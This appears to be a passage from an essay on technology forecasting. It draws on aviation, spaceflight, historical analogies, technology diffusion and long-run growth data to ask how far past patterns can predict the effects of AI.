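The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 because an aircraft could finally fly the distance, not because aircraft suddenly became faster. Grace (2020), summarising AI Impacts' results, points out that the Wrights' first aircraft could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aircraft got faster over the next sixteen years, but the record did not reflect any of that progress until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. Someone who followed both the speed and the range of aircraft could have predicted the 1919 jump. The first intercontinental missiles later produced a similar jump in the speed of delivering weapons.

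The record for airspeed over any distance looks much smoother. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) finds only one jump between 1903 and 1976 that equalled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. In March 1956 a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour. The record had been rising by an average of 16 miles per hour a year, so the gain of 310 equalled about 19 years of progress.

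For other inventions too, the size of the jump depends on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of more than 2,000 years in the speed of sending a short message. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per unit of weight, yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Jumps were most common in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship. The 16 measures of this kind had an average of 4.6 jumps of more than ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22.

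Grace counts 37 trends, although the project's main page says 38. Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust. A jump was large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged the new point to be clearly outside any plausible extension of the earlier trend. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, and 14% of its total progress came from them.

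These rates need adjusting before they are used in a forecast. AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions, many from people it had asked for examples of sudden progress, sometimes for a reward. It then favoured measures that seemed likely to contain jumps and had usable data. The collection leaves out most technologies that improved steadily, so AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. The sample is also lopsided, since four of the ten large and robust events concerned the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The two trends in AI, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition from 2010 to 2012, had no jump of more than ten years.

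### Poor first versions and faster progress afterwards

Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts writes in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) that the first version of a breakthrough technology is usually almost useless. On the first nonstop transatlantic flight, Alcock and Brown took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in an Irish bog. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable failed after about three weeks.

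Korzekwa attributes this to inventors sacrificing everything else to reach a milestone. For example, a bomber designed to cross an ocean has to carry fuel at the expense of bombs. His clearest exception is the atomic bomb. Its materials were so scarce, and the war so urgent, that the designers solved many practical problems before they tested anything.

Progress often speeds up after the first version of a new technology. The average speed of sailing ships across the Atlantic took roughly 300 years to double. Steamships doubled theirs in about 50 years, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in less than 40. A crude first version leaves many easy improvements to make, and engineers learn from using it. Across the whole collection, Grace found fifteen trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Korzekwa names computer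 chips as a counterexample, because their performance improved at a steady rate even as the underlying technology changed.

Korzekwa also finds that experts often disagree about what will work until someone demonstrates it. He presents all these patterns as impressions and puts the chance that at least one is mostly wrong at about 50%. His examples come largely from the search for jumps, so they share its bias. They are also all successes, so a poor first version alone is not evidence that rapid progress will follow.

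A more basic objection is that a historian who can choose the measure, the starting date and the period can make almost any invention look gradual. Nuclear weapons look gradual if the measure is cost, but their military importance came from how much energy a single bomber could carry. If some smooth measure always exists, finding one doesn't help us predict whether an invention will take the world by surprise. Some critics conclude that forecasters should study the underlying science instead of past trends. Physicists could calculate how much energy fission would release by comparing the masses of atoms before and after it, but they could not have learned this from any trend in conventional explosives.

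The objection is a good reason to choose the measure before looking at the data, and to choose one tied to the effect that matters. A traveller in 1919 would have cared about the time to cross the ocean, which fell suddenly, though for decades few people could buy a ticket. The case for relying on science alone is weaker. Newcomb started from a correct physical law and still reached the wrong answer because he guessed badly about what engineers would build.

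### Why airliners stopped getting faster

After 1956, the airspeed record rose by an average of 129 miles per hour a year, reaching 2,070 in 1965. An SR-71 reached 2,193 in 1976, and no jet has officially beaten it since. A forecaster who extended the trend up to 1965 would have expected a record of nearly 10,000 miles per hour by 2026.

Airliner speeds levelled off even earlier. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and the more successful Boeing 707 followed in 1958. According to MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, the 707 cruised at 525 knots, while airliners in 2009 cruised at 480 to 510 knots. Slate reported in 2011 that a flight from New York to Denver took 19 minutes longer than in 1983, though Quartz's *Why does it still take six hours to fly across the US?* attributes part of the slowdown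 on American routes to congestion and time at the gate.

Speeds levelled off mainly because flying faster takes more fuel. Drag grows roughly with the square of speed, so flying 10% faster takes about 21% more energy (1.1² = 1.21). Drag rises much more steeply near the speed of sound. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it becomes supersonic before the aircraft does, and this creates shock waves that add to the drag. Most jet airliners therefore cruise at about 80 to 85% of the speed of sound.

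Modern jet engines have a large fan at the front that pushes up to 93% of the air around the turbine instead of through it. This saves fuel, but the engines work best at slightly lower speeds than older designs. A slower aircraft can also have wings that sweep back less, which makes it lighter and cheaper.

Concorde showed that airliners could fly much faster, but at a higher cost. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 at about twice the speed of sound and could fly from New York to London in just under three and a half hours, compared with about seven today. It burned far more fuel per passenger than slower airliners, and only British Airways and Air France bought it, 14 aircraft in total.

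Noise ruled out many other routes. A supersonic aircraft creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the United States, and many other countries had similar rules. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* blames the ban and governments that built supersonic airliners before the technology was efficient enough. Boom is developing a supersonic airliner, so it has an interest in that explanation. The ban clearly reduced the market, but airlines could fly Concorde across the Atlantic for 27 years, and nearly all of them chose slower aircraft.

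Air travel kept improving in ways that mattered more to most passengers:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per passenger-mile on American domestic flights | 6.1 cents in 1960 (about 36 cents in 2000 prices) | 14.6 cents in 2000 |
| Risk of death per passenger boarding, worldwide | 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 | 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022 |
| Airline passengers a year, worldwide | about 310 million in 1970 | about 4.5 billion in 2019 |

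Fares per mile fell by almost 60% after inflation, partly because aircraft became larger and federal control over American fares ended after 1978. Mental Floss' *Why Planes Don’t Fly Any Faster Than They Did in the 1960s* says that tickets in the 1960s could cost up to five times as much as today, though this probably describes the most expensive ones. The risk of death fell by about 97%, and the number of passengers grew more than fourteenfold. A forecaster who measured only speed would have concluded that aviation had stopped developing just before most of the growth in passenger numbers.

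### Supersonic projects in 2026

The American ban on supersonic flight over land may end soon. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes to allow it if the boom's pressure at ground level stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. A presidential order requires the agency to finish the rule by June 2027. The ban was still in force in August 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026).

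Aircraft can meet such a limit in two ways. One is to fly only a little faster than sound at high altitude, which can bend the shock waves upwards before they reach the ground. Boom's small test aircraft did this in early 2025. The other is to give the aircraft a shape that should soften the boom to a thump, which NASA is testing with the experimental X-59. The X-59 recently reached 1.53 times the speed of sound, according to UNIAN's *У США побудують новий "Конкорд"*.

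Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at fares similar to today's business class. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) reports that the company has 130 orders and pre-orders. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and other manufacturers declined to join, so Boom is building its own engine. It first ran the engine's core on 21 November 2026 and expects to test a complete engine around mid-2027. The same core will first go into turbines that generate electricity for AI data centres, a business that Boom hopes will pay for the airliner.

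Boom's Overture airliner was due to enter service in 2029, but the head of United Airlines, one of its customers, called that date unworkable. According to Estado de Minas' *O projeto de avião supersônico de passageiros da Boom Supersonic* (2026), Boom's chief executive then conceded a delay of up to two years. Even if Overture meets the later date, it will cruise at 1.7 times the speed of sound, slower than Concorde did in 1976.

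## Spaceflight and the failure of simple extrapolation

Astronauts reached the Moon just as airliners were settling at the speeds they still fly today. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 and put Yuri Gagarin into orbit in April 1961. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon in July 1969, less than twelve years after Sputnik. Many people expected just as much progress in the following decades. But nobody travelled as far as the Moon between December 1972 and April 2026, and nobody has yet gone far beyond it.

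### From missiles to the Moon

Soviet engineers had designed Sputnik's rocket, the R-7, to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Until then, piloted aircraft were the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* (2020) puts the missile's speed at about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to roughly 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. The speed is uncertain, but the jump was almost certainly more than 100 years, because a missile slow enough to make the jump smaller than that could not have crossed the ocean. Later missiles have not been much faster.

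A rocket that can carry a warhead to another continent nearly reaches orbital speed, so the R-7 could launch Sputnik within weeks of its first full-range flight. Modified missiles also carried the first Soviet and American astronauts into orbit, so defence budgets had paid for much of early spaceflight. The Soyuz-2.1b, a descendant of the R-7, flew three times in November 2026, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Россия провела три космических запуска в ноябре, США — 12, Китай — 11*, 2026).

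The Moon landing needed a much larger rocket, the Saturn V, and much more money. President John F. Kennedy proposed the landing six weeks after Gagarin's flight, as part of the worldwide contest with the Soviet Union. NASA's share of federal spending rose to about 4.4% in 1966, then fell to 2.3% by 1969 and 1% by 1975. It has been around 0.4% in recent years.

In 1969 President Richard Nixon appointed the Space Task Group to plan what should follow the Apollo Moon programme. Its report, *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), records that NASA's yearly spending had peaked at almost $6 billion, when 420,000 people worked for the agency and its contractors. By the Moon landing, spending had fallen to about $4 billion and the workforce to about 190,000. A forecaster who watched the budget instead of the flights would have seen the programme shrinking before anyone reached the Moon.

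### What planners expected in 1969

Vice-President Spiro Agnew, who chaired the group, asked NASA for a plan to reach Mars. Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the Saturn V, presented it on 4 August 1969, according to NASA's *Manned Mars Landing*. NASA thought a crew could go in 1981 if technology were the only limit. That was twelve years after the Moon landing, which had come twelve years after Sputnik.

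The group rejected that pace as unaffordable and offered three options. Under the most ambitious, NASA would build a lunar base and a 50-person station in Earth orbit and send a crew to Mars in the mid-1980s, and its budget would rise to between $8 billion and $10 billion by 1980. A slower option scheduled the Mars mission for 1986, and the cheapest left its date open. Time's *The Price of Mars* reported the group's view that reaching Mars in the mid-1980s need not cost much more than the $24 billion Apollo programme.

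| Proposal | Date in the 1969 plans | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable shuttle operating like an airliner | 1977 | First flight in 1981; at most nine flights a year |
| Space station for 6 to 12 people | 1977 | The International Space Station has had a crew since 2000 |
| Station orbiting the Moon, then a base on its surface | From the late 1970s | Neither exists |
| Crewed mission to Mars | 1981, the mid-1980s or later in the century | No crew has gone |

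Some people expected to go into space themselves. Pan American World Airways collected about 93,000 names for future Moon flights between 1968 and 1971, but joining the list was free, so it is better evidence of curiosity than of demand. *A Melancholic Space Age Anniversary*, by the historian Walter McDougall, described disappointment fifty years after Sputnik that people had achieved little more than the most modest extrapolations of the 1950s had predicted.

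The Space Task Group made its forecasts conditional on funding, and they look better when judged on that basis. It warned that NASA would have to stop flying people if its budget fell to between $2 billion and $3 billion. NASA spent about $5 billion in 1980, or about $2.2 billion at 1969 prices, and no American went into space between July 1975 and April 1981. The group was too pessimistic about how long the gap would last, since NASA then flew the Space Shuttle for thirty years. Those who expected astronauts on Mars by the 1980s had extrapolated from past achievements and assumed that the funding would come.

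### Why people stayed close to Earth

Apollo had achieved its political purpose. The group wrote that the United States had won the race for the time being, and that the public no longer felt the frustration over Soviet successes that in 1961 had helped justify the landing. According to Slotkin's *A railroad in space*, George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, warned in 1969 that the Vietnam War and unrest at home had put its funding in doubt. Mueller saw cheaper flight as the main challenge after Apollo.

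The Shuttle did not make spaceflight cheap. The Roots of Progress, drawing on McDougall's history of spaceflight, describes how three administrations insisted on building it with too little money. NASA gave up on making it fully reusable, but went on exaggerating its abilities and underestimating its cost. Over the programme's life, a flight cost about $1.5 billion and could carry up to 27,500 kilograms, which works out to about $55,000 per kilogram with a full load. By most estimates, the Saturn V had cost several times less per kilogram.

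At such prices, human spaceflight could not have a large market. The Shuttle usually carried up to seven people, so seven tourists would each have had to pay more than $200 million to cover the cost of a flight. Governments paid for nearly all the seats and had no reason to buy many more.

Satellites had a much better business case than human spaceflight. A satellite needs no food or air, can work for years and does not have to come back. It sends information, which weighs nothing, so one launch can serve millions of users. In 1969 the Space Task Group could already point to working satellites for communication, navigation and weather forecasting. Forecasts were once much worse for the southern hemisphere, where oceans leave few places for weather stations, than for the northern hemisphere, but satellite data had nearly closed the gap by the early 2000s. The American military built the Global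 Positioning System (GPS) for its own forces, and drivers and phone users around the world later adopted it. A forecaster who judged the space age by how far people travelled would have missed these uses of satellites.

### The railway as a precedent for spaceflight

In 1962 NASA gave the American Academy of Arts and Sciences $181,000 to study how the space programme would affect American life. The study tried to anticipate these effects from history, and its first book was *The Railroad and the Space Program: An Exploration in Historical Analogy* (1965), edited by Bruce Mazlish, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Jonathan Coopersmith, a historian of technology, describes the project in a chapter of *Remembering the Space Age* (2008).

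The contributors compared railways and spaceflight as investments, as challenges for managers and engineers, and as influences on local politics and the imagination. But they never met to discuss their work, and most wrote about railways and added at most a few paragraphs on space at the end. The economist Kenneth Boulding wrote in a review that these endings reminded him of the tributes to Marxism-Leninism in otherwise sensible Russian books.

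Mazlish thought that an analogy could reveal possibilities but could not prove what would happen. He wanted historians to compare whole systems instead of two isolated features, base the comparison on detailed research, and examine a wide and fair sample of effects. He also thought that railways had permanently changed how people thought about time and distance, so later advances in transport would seem less novel, and that better research might not solve this problem.

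He ended with five generalisations about large technologies:

- Their effects are complex and have many causes.
- There are usually other technical ways to reach the same economic goal.
- They help some places and activities and harm others.
- Their effects change as they develop.
- National habits and institutions shape both their development and their effects.

Coopersmith thinks these generalisations have held up well, although people who use analogies often ignore them. Satellites fit at least two of them. Undersea fibre-optic cables took over most intercontinental telephone and data traffic from satellites, and American submarines used navigation satellites decades before drivers did. But the generalisations are so broad that few outcomes could contradict them, and they don't help predict how large an effect will be or when it will arrive.

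The economic historian Robert Fogel made testable forecasts about the space programme. He asked whether it would raise national income more than investing the same resources elsewhere. In his view, railways had mainly reduced the cost of transport that canals and wagons could also provide. He doubted that rockets would transform transport on Earth, and expected their greatest contribution to be knowledge from places that nothing else could reach. Coopersmith calls this the most accurate and most ignored prediction in the book, but it now seems incomplete because satellites have also become a large commercial business.

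Fogel also doubted the value of spinoffs, the everyday products that come out of research for a large programme. In its first decade, NASA nevertheless spent about half of its nearly $35 million budget for impact studies on tracking and promoting the transfer of technology to other industries. NASA's later collection, *Historical Studies in the Societal Impact of Spaceflight* (2016), supports his caution, saying that spinoffs make good stories for the public but may not be the main way NASA contributes to technology.

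One of Fogel's arguments rested on another failed forecast. He assumed that supersonic airliners were about to become common, and calculated that a passenger rocket could save at most five hours compared with them. Supersonic airliners never became common, so a rocket would save more time than he thought. He was still right about the outcome, since no company carries passengers between cities by rocket.

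Coopersmith judges the project a failure by its own ambitions. The railway book offered officials no conclusions they could use, and NASA never set up an office to track the social effects of spaceflight. The project had more influence through *Social Indicators* (1966), a book on measuring whether life in a society is improving, and so did more to help people measure social change than predict it. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Space Exploration and Society*, researchers have since built detailed records of poverty, health care, education and family structure.

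### Cheaper rockets and a return to the Moon

A writer in Natural History (2006) complained that nobody had built a more powerful rocket than the Saturn V, while computers and mobile phones had improved enormously. There were then only about 60 orbital launches a year, fewer than half as many as in the late 1960s. Extrapolating from that decline would have been as misleading as extrapolating from the trend in 1969.

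SpaceX first landed the lower stage of a Falcon 9 rocket in 2015 and flew a used one in 2017. By 2025 its list price was about $70 million for a rocket that could carry about 17,500 kilograms to low orbit and still return its lower stage. This is about $4,000 per kilogram, less than a tenth of the Shuttle's cost. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* counts a record 329 attempts to reach orbit in 2025. Aviation Week's *Global Orbital Launch Rate Jumped 25% In 2025* (2026) reports 165 Falcon 9 flights that year.

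Growth has since paused. iXBT counted 279 launches in the first eleven months of 2026, four fewer than in the same period of 2025. But SpaceX is developing Starship, a rocket that is larger than the Saturn V and that the company hopes to reuse completely. In November the arms of its launch tower caught a returning Starship upper stage for the first time.

Satellites account for most of the recovery. By mid-October 2026, SpaceX had carried almost 2,000 of the 2,400 tonnes put into orbit worldwide that year, according to iXBT. Its Falcon 9 flights mostly launched commercial cargo and satellites for Starlink, its own internet service. SpaceX had found a large market that could pay for frequent launches, something human spaceflight had never had.

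People have returned to the Moon more slowly. In April 2026 the four astronauts of Artemis II flew around it without landing, the first crew to make the journey in more than half a century (OPB, *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown*, 2026). They went 252,756 miles from Earth, only about 2% further than Apollo 13 in 1970 (Oman Observer, *Artemis II astronauts safely back on Earth*).

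NASA had planned a Moon landing for its next mission, Artemis III, but now intends to use the mission to test docking with commercial landers in Earth orbit. In October the agency expected to launch it in mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that NASA hopes to land a crew in 2028 but has not chosen between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. China is aiming for about 2030. Even if NASA keeps to its schedule, its landing will come 59 years after the first crewed Moon landing.

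### How far AI resembles Apollo

National rivalry still helps to justify Moon missions. In Discover's *Major Changes to NASA’s Artemis III and Artemis IV Missions* (2026), NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, defends the new schedule by citing competition from the country's greatest geopolitical adversary. Supporters of faster AI development in the United States make a similar argument about China. AI also resembles Apollo in that a few organisations spend very large sums on it. NASA's history shows that such spending can fall quickly once the political reason for it weakens. Unlike the Moon race, however, AI development has no agreed finish line.

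AI differs most from Apollo in who pays. Apollo had one customer, the American government, which wanted a particular achievement and cut its spending as it got close. Millions of people and companies buy AI services for their own purposes, and they would have reason to keep buying even if the rivalry with China ended. In this respect AI is more like satellites, because a provider can serve many users without transporting them.

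AI progress could slow even with paying customers, because AI companies also depend on investors who expect much larger sales in future, and investors can change their minds as Congress did. Paying customers also do not ensure progress on every measure. AI customers could come to prefer cheaper systems to more capable ones, unless the extra capability is worth more to them than it costs. Most airline passengers made a similar choice when they preferred cheaper tickets to faster flights.

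## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Cost limited both air travel and spaceflight, but the other technologies that people compare with AI faced different obstacles and spread at very different speeds.

| Technology | First working version | First mass product | Years from 10% to 50% of US households | What limited its spread | Main unforeseen effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | About 1830 (Faraday's experiments) | 1882 (Edison's New York power station) | About 17 | Scarce grid power; factories built for steam | New factory layouts mattered more than savings on fuel |
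| Cinema | Early 1890s | 1905–1907 (nickelodeons) | – | Too few permanent cinemas | Recorded sound cost about half of theatre musicians their jobs |
| Cars | 1886 | 1908 (Model T) | Under 15 (estimate) | Price, then roads | Suburbs that depended on imported oil |
| Radio | 1890s (wireless telegraph) | Early 1920s | About 6 | Stations and programmes | Relief money went to places with more listeners |
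| Television | 1923 | Late 1940s | 3 to 4 | Wartime ban, then a freeze on licences | Lower turnout in midterm elections |
| Aviation | 1903 | 1950s (jet airliners) | – | Fuel, fares and noise | Most growth in passengers came after speeds levelled off |
| Spaceflight | 1957 | Satellite services; none for travel | – | Launch costs and too few customers | Drivers navigate by military satellites |

The household figures for electricity, radio and television are interpolated between dates in the Census Bureau's historical series. The one for cars is a rougher estimate from registrations. There were about a tenth as many motor vehicles as households around 1915 and, by Gordon's count, 89% as many in 1930. Some of these were lorries or second cars, but more than half of households probably had a car by then. Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019) gives much longer times for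 the full rise from 10% to 90%: 74 years for cars, 66 for telephones and 19 for colour television. Most of the 74 years for cars therefore came after half of households already had one.

### Patterns that hold and patterns that fail

In most of these cases, the largest effects came only after people had reorganised other things to suit the technology, such as factories for electric motors or shops for customers with cars. Change came quickly where one owner could make it alone, as at Ford's plant or in cinemas that installed sound. The delay seems to depend on how many separate people and organisations have to change.

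Economists call the other things a technology needs its complements. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) gives the example of roads, petrol stations and repair services for cars. Radio needed programmes, and manufacturers such as RCA bought stations in the 1920s to help sell their sets, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *US Household Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025*. Television spread fastest because most of its complements already existed, whereas human spaceflight never had enough customers who could pay for it.

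The effects were also uneven, and most of the losses, such as those of theatre musicians, did not show up in national averages. Even the direction of an effect could vary by place. Television, for example, had opposite effects on voter turnout in the United States and Norway.

The cases differ, however, in how quickly the technologies spread. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fits a trend line to American data, on which the time a technology takes to reach 70% of households falls from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. But individual technologies lie far from that line. Telephones took about six decades to reach that share, while television took less than a decade, in the 1950s.

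Fast adoption does not predict a large effect on output either. Television went from 10% to 50% of American homes about five times as fast as electricity, but it changed how people spent their evenings more than it changed production. Cinema also filled theatres across the country but added very little to economic growth.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, explain part of the difference. An invention like the light bulb raises productivity growth while people are adopting it. Once nearly everyone has it, output per hour stays higher, but its growth returns to the earlier rate. General-purpose technologies such as the dynamo can raise growth for longer because they lead to further inventions, and so can research tools such as the microscope.

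### Why growth stayed near 2% a year

For a forecaster, the most important fact about this period is how little the American growth rate changed. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2016) reports that output per person, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, an average increase of about 2% a year.

| Period | Average growth per head, % a year |
|---|---|
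| 1870–1929 | 1.76 |
| 1929–1950 | about 2.4 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82 |
| 1995–2007 | 2.13 |
| 1870–2007 | 2.03 |

The figure for 1929 to 1950 is derived from Jones's averages for longer periods. No period comes close to 3%, let alone the 30% that would count as explosive growth.

Small differences in the rate still matter over a lifetime. A forecaster in 1929 who expected growth to continue at 1.76% would have predicted output per head 3.9 times as high in 2007. It was 5.6 times as high, so the forecast would have been about 30% too low. The same method would have done much worse in 1820. Across Western Europe and the United States, Jones puts growth at 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1820, 1.24% between 1820 and 1900, and 1.94% between 1900 and 2006. Growth has been steady only since the late nineteenth century, after a large acceleration.

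The steady rate may mean that no single technology can change the growth of a whole economy very much. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains this by bottlenecks, which he calls weak links. If a product needs twenty steps and a machine makes seventeen of them instant, the other three still limit output. A phone today has about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Jones estimates that even unlimited free software would make Americans only about 2% richer, because software makes up about 2% of the economy. As with cinema, falling prices have also kept information technology small in money terms, at less than 5% of American output.

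Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) offers the other reading, that the extraordinary inventions of the past 150 years may have been necessary just to maintain growth of 2%. This fits the light bulb example, because if the boost from each invention fades, an economy needs new ones to keep growing at the same rate. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible, and says AI might be the latest idea to keep growth at 2% for a while longer.

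On both readings, AI could leave the growth rate unchanged, but they differ on what would happen without it. Suppose growth in output per head stays at 2% a year with AI but would fall to 1% without it. After thirty years, output per head would be about 34% higher than without AI, even though growth had not accelerated. A steady growth rate therefore does not show that a technology had little effect.

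The evidence does not settle which reading is right, and both could be partly true. The strictest version of the first reading is hard to defend, because productivity growth did rise for about a decade with electrified factories and again with computers. Automation also contributed to the steady 2% growth throughout. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that in the tasks that make up American production, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. It concludes that automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Jones thinks growth could eventually accelerate a great deal if AI removes most of the remaining bottlenecks, though he expects this to take decades.

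### Gordon's special century

Gordon thinks the steady average hides a single exceptional period. In his account, a cluster of inventions in the late nineteenth century transformed nearly every part of American life by 1970, including food, clothing, housing, transport, health and work. Many of these gains could happen only once. For example, a family can't stop carrying water from a well twice, and the urban share of the population, which rose from 24.9% in 1870 to 73.7% in 1970, could not rise by as much again.

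His evidence is that output per hour grew by 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8% from 1920 to 1970 and 1.7% after 1970. At 2.8%, output per hour quadruples in fifty years, while at 1.8% it rises less than two and a half times. Since 1970, total factor productivity has grown barely a third as fast as it did between 1920 and 1970.

These figures vary more than growth per head because working hours changed too. Between 1920 and 1970, Americans took part of their gains as a shorter working week, and the baby boom increased the number of people too young to work, so output per head grew more slowly than output per hour. From about 1970 to 1995, women moved from housework into paid jobs, so output per head grew faster than output per hour while productivity growth was weak. The steadiness of growth per head is therefore partly a coincidence, because changes in hours happened to offset changes in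 productivity growth.

Gordon dates most of the gains to 1920–1970, decades after the inventions themselves, because the inventions took that long to spread. He gives much of the credit to the petrol engine as well as to electricity. He argues that rapid progress since 1970 has mostly been confined to entertainment, communications and information technology, on which Americans spent only about 7% of GDP in 2014. Computers roughly doubled productivity growth, but only from 1996 to 2004.

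In The New York Review of Books, the economist William Nordhaus checked the slowdown against productivity estimates from other sources. On his figures, total factor productivity grew by 1.7% a year from 1890 to 1970 and by 1.0% from 1970 to 2014. This confirms the slowdown, but Nordhaus's series rises more smoothly before 1970 than Gordon's and does not show the unusually strong growth that Gordon finds during the Depression and the Second World War. Nordhaus attributes the slowdown to many causes, including higher energy prices, regulation, the shift from manufacturing to services and a decline in fundamental inventions.

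Some critics reply that official statistics miss much of what recent technology provides, such as free online services. The statistics do miss a lot. Nordhaus calculates that lighting a room for 50,000 hours costs about $350 with old-fashioned bulbs ($50 for the bulbs and $300 for electricity) and $35 with an LED bulb. Although the price of light has fallen by 90%, statisticians treat the LED as a new product and record no price drop when it arrives.

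However, statisticians made this kind of error with earlier technologies too. They missed most of the benefit of electric light, running water and antibiotics, and radio programmes were free to listeners long before search engines existed. Gordon argues that the missing gains were larger during the special century than before or after it. Nordhaus agrees about health, and studies that put a value on longer lives find the largest gains in the same period. Correcting the statistics could therefore make the slowdown since 1970 look worse.

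Gordon's forecast is less convincing than his history. In 2016, before AI systems could write programs or prove new theorems, he predicted that average income per person would grow by only 0.7% a year over the following quarter-century, because he saw no coming inventions as broad as those of the late nineteenth century. The fact that some past gains can't be repeated is also little evidence against new kinds of gains. For example, Conversable Economist suggests that AI might help researchers add decades of healthy life, which could matter more to people than AI's effect on output. Longer lives were among the greatest gains of Gordon's special century, and a second increase on that scale would count heavily against his claim that the century was unique.

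### How much of the economy each generation remakes

DeLong, in *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, offers a way to reconcile dramatic inventions with steady averages. He estimates that in every thirty years since 1870, about a fifth of the world economy has become five times as productive, while the other four-fifths has improved by about 25%. Together these give

0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2

so average productivity doubles in each generation, or grows by about 2.3% a year. A different, though overlapping, fifth of the economy changes each time. For people working in it, little remains as it was thirty years earlier, while most others mainly notice cheaper or better products.

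These round numbers come from a draft essay and are better as an illustration than as measurements, but they show what would have to change for AI to break the pattern. If half of the economy became five times as productive in thirty years and the rest improved by 25%, average productivity would roughly triple, growing by about 3.9% a year. That would be much faster than in any period in Jones's series but far slower than explosive growth. The calculation ignores that an industry's share of spending tends to shrink as its prices fall, which would lower overall growth.

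### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

The date a country adopts a technology is a poor guide to how much people use it afterwards. In a country with one telephone exchange, most people may never make a call. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, therefore measured arrival and depth of use separately. They plotted the use of each technology over time and found that the curves had similar shapes in different countries. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means people use it less, even after allowing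 for the country's income.

| Technology | Invention | Average lag before arrival (years) | Use in the average country, as a share of the Western level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 26 | 61% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

The 25 technologies in the study took an average of 42 years after invention to reach a country. This lag fell most in poor countries, so arrival dates converged. But rich and poor countries differed more in how much they used recent inventions once they arrived than they had with those of two centuries ago. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times by 2000, so the ratio grew nearly fourfold. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in the spread of technology alone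 would have made it grow by a factor of 2.9. Much of the divergence is due to late arrival in the nineteenth century and to lower use in the twentieth.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies no longer follow a logistic S-curve once researchers count how much each adopter uses them. The number of users can level off while each of them keeps using the technology more. A forecaster who counts only how many people have tried AI could miss this growth in use.

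Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies, adding electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile network. The average lag was 41 years, ranging from 117 years for mechanical spindles to two for 4G networks. They also found signs that the gap in use was closing for the newest technologies. For 4G, use in developing countries was at 135% of the level in advanced economies.

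Both results for mobile networks should be treated with caution. Fink and colleagues date the invention of 4G to its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, but the invention of solar power to a laboratory cell in 1954, so the two lags are not comparable. They also measure 4G use by the number of people within reach of a network, including people who have no phone or cannot afford data. The evidence that technologies now arrive sooner is still strong, because lags were already falling among older inventions, but the evidence that poor countries now use them as deeply as rich countries do is much weaker.

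### Missing failures and shared causes

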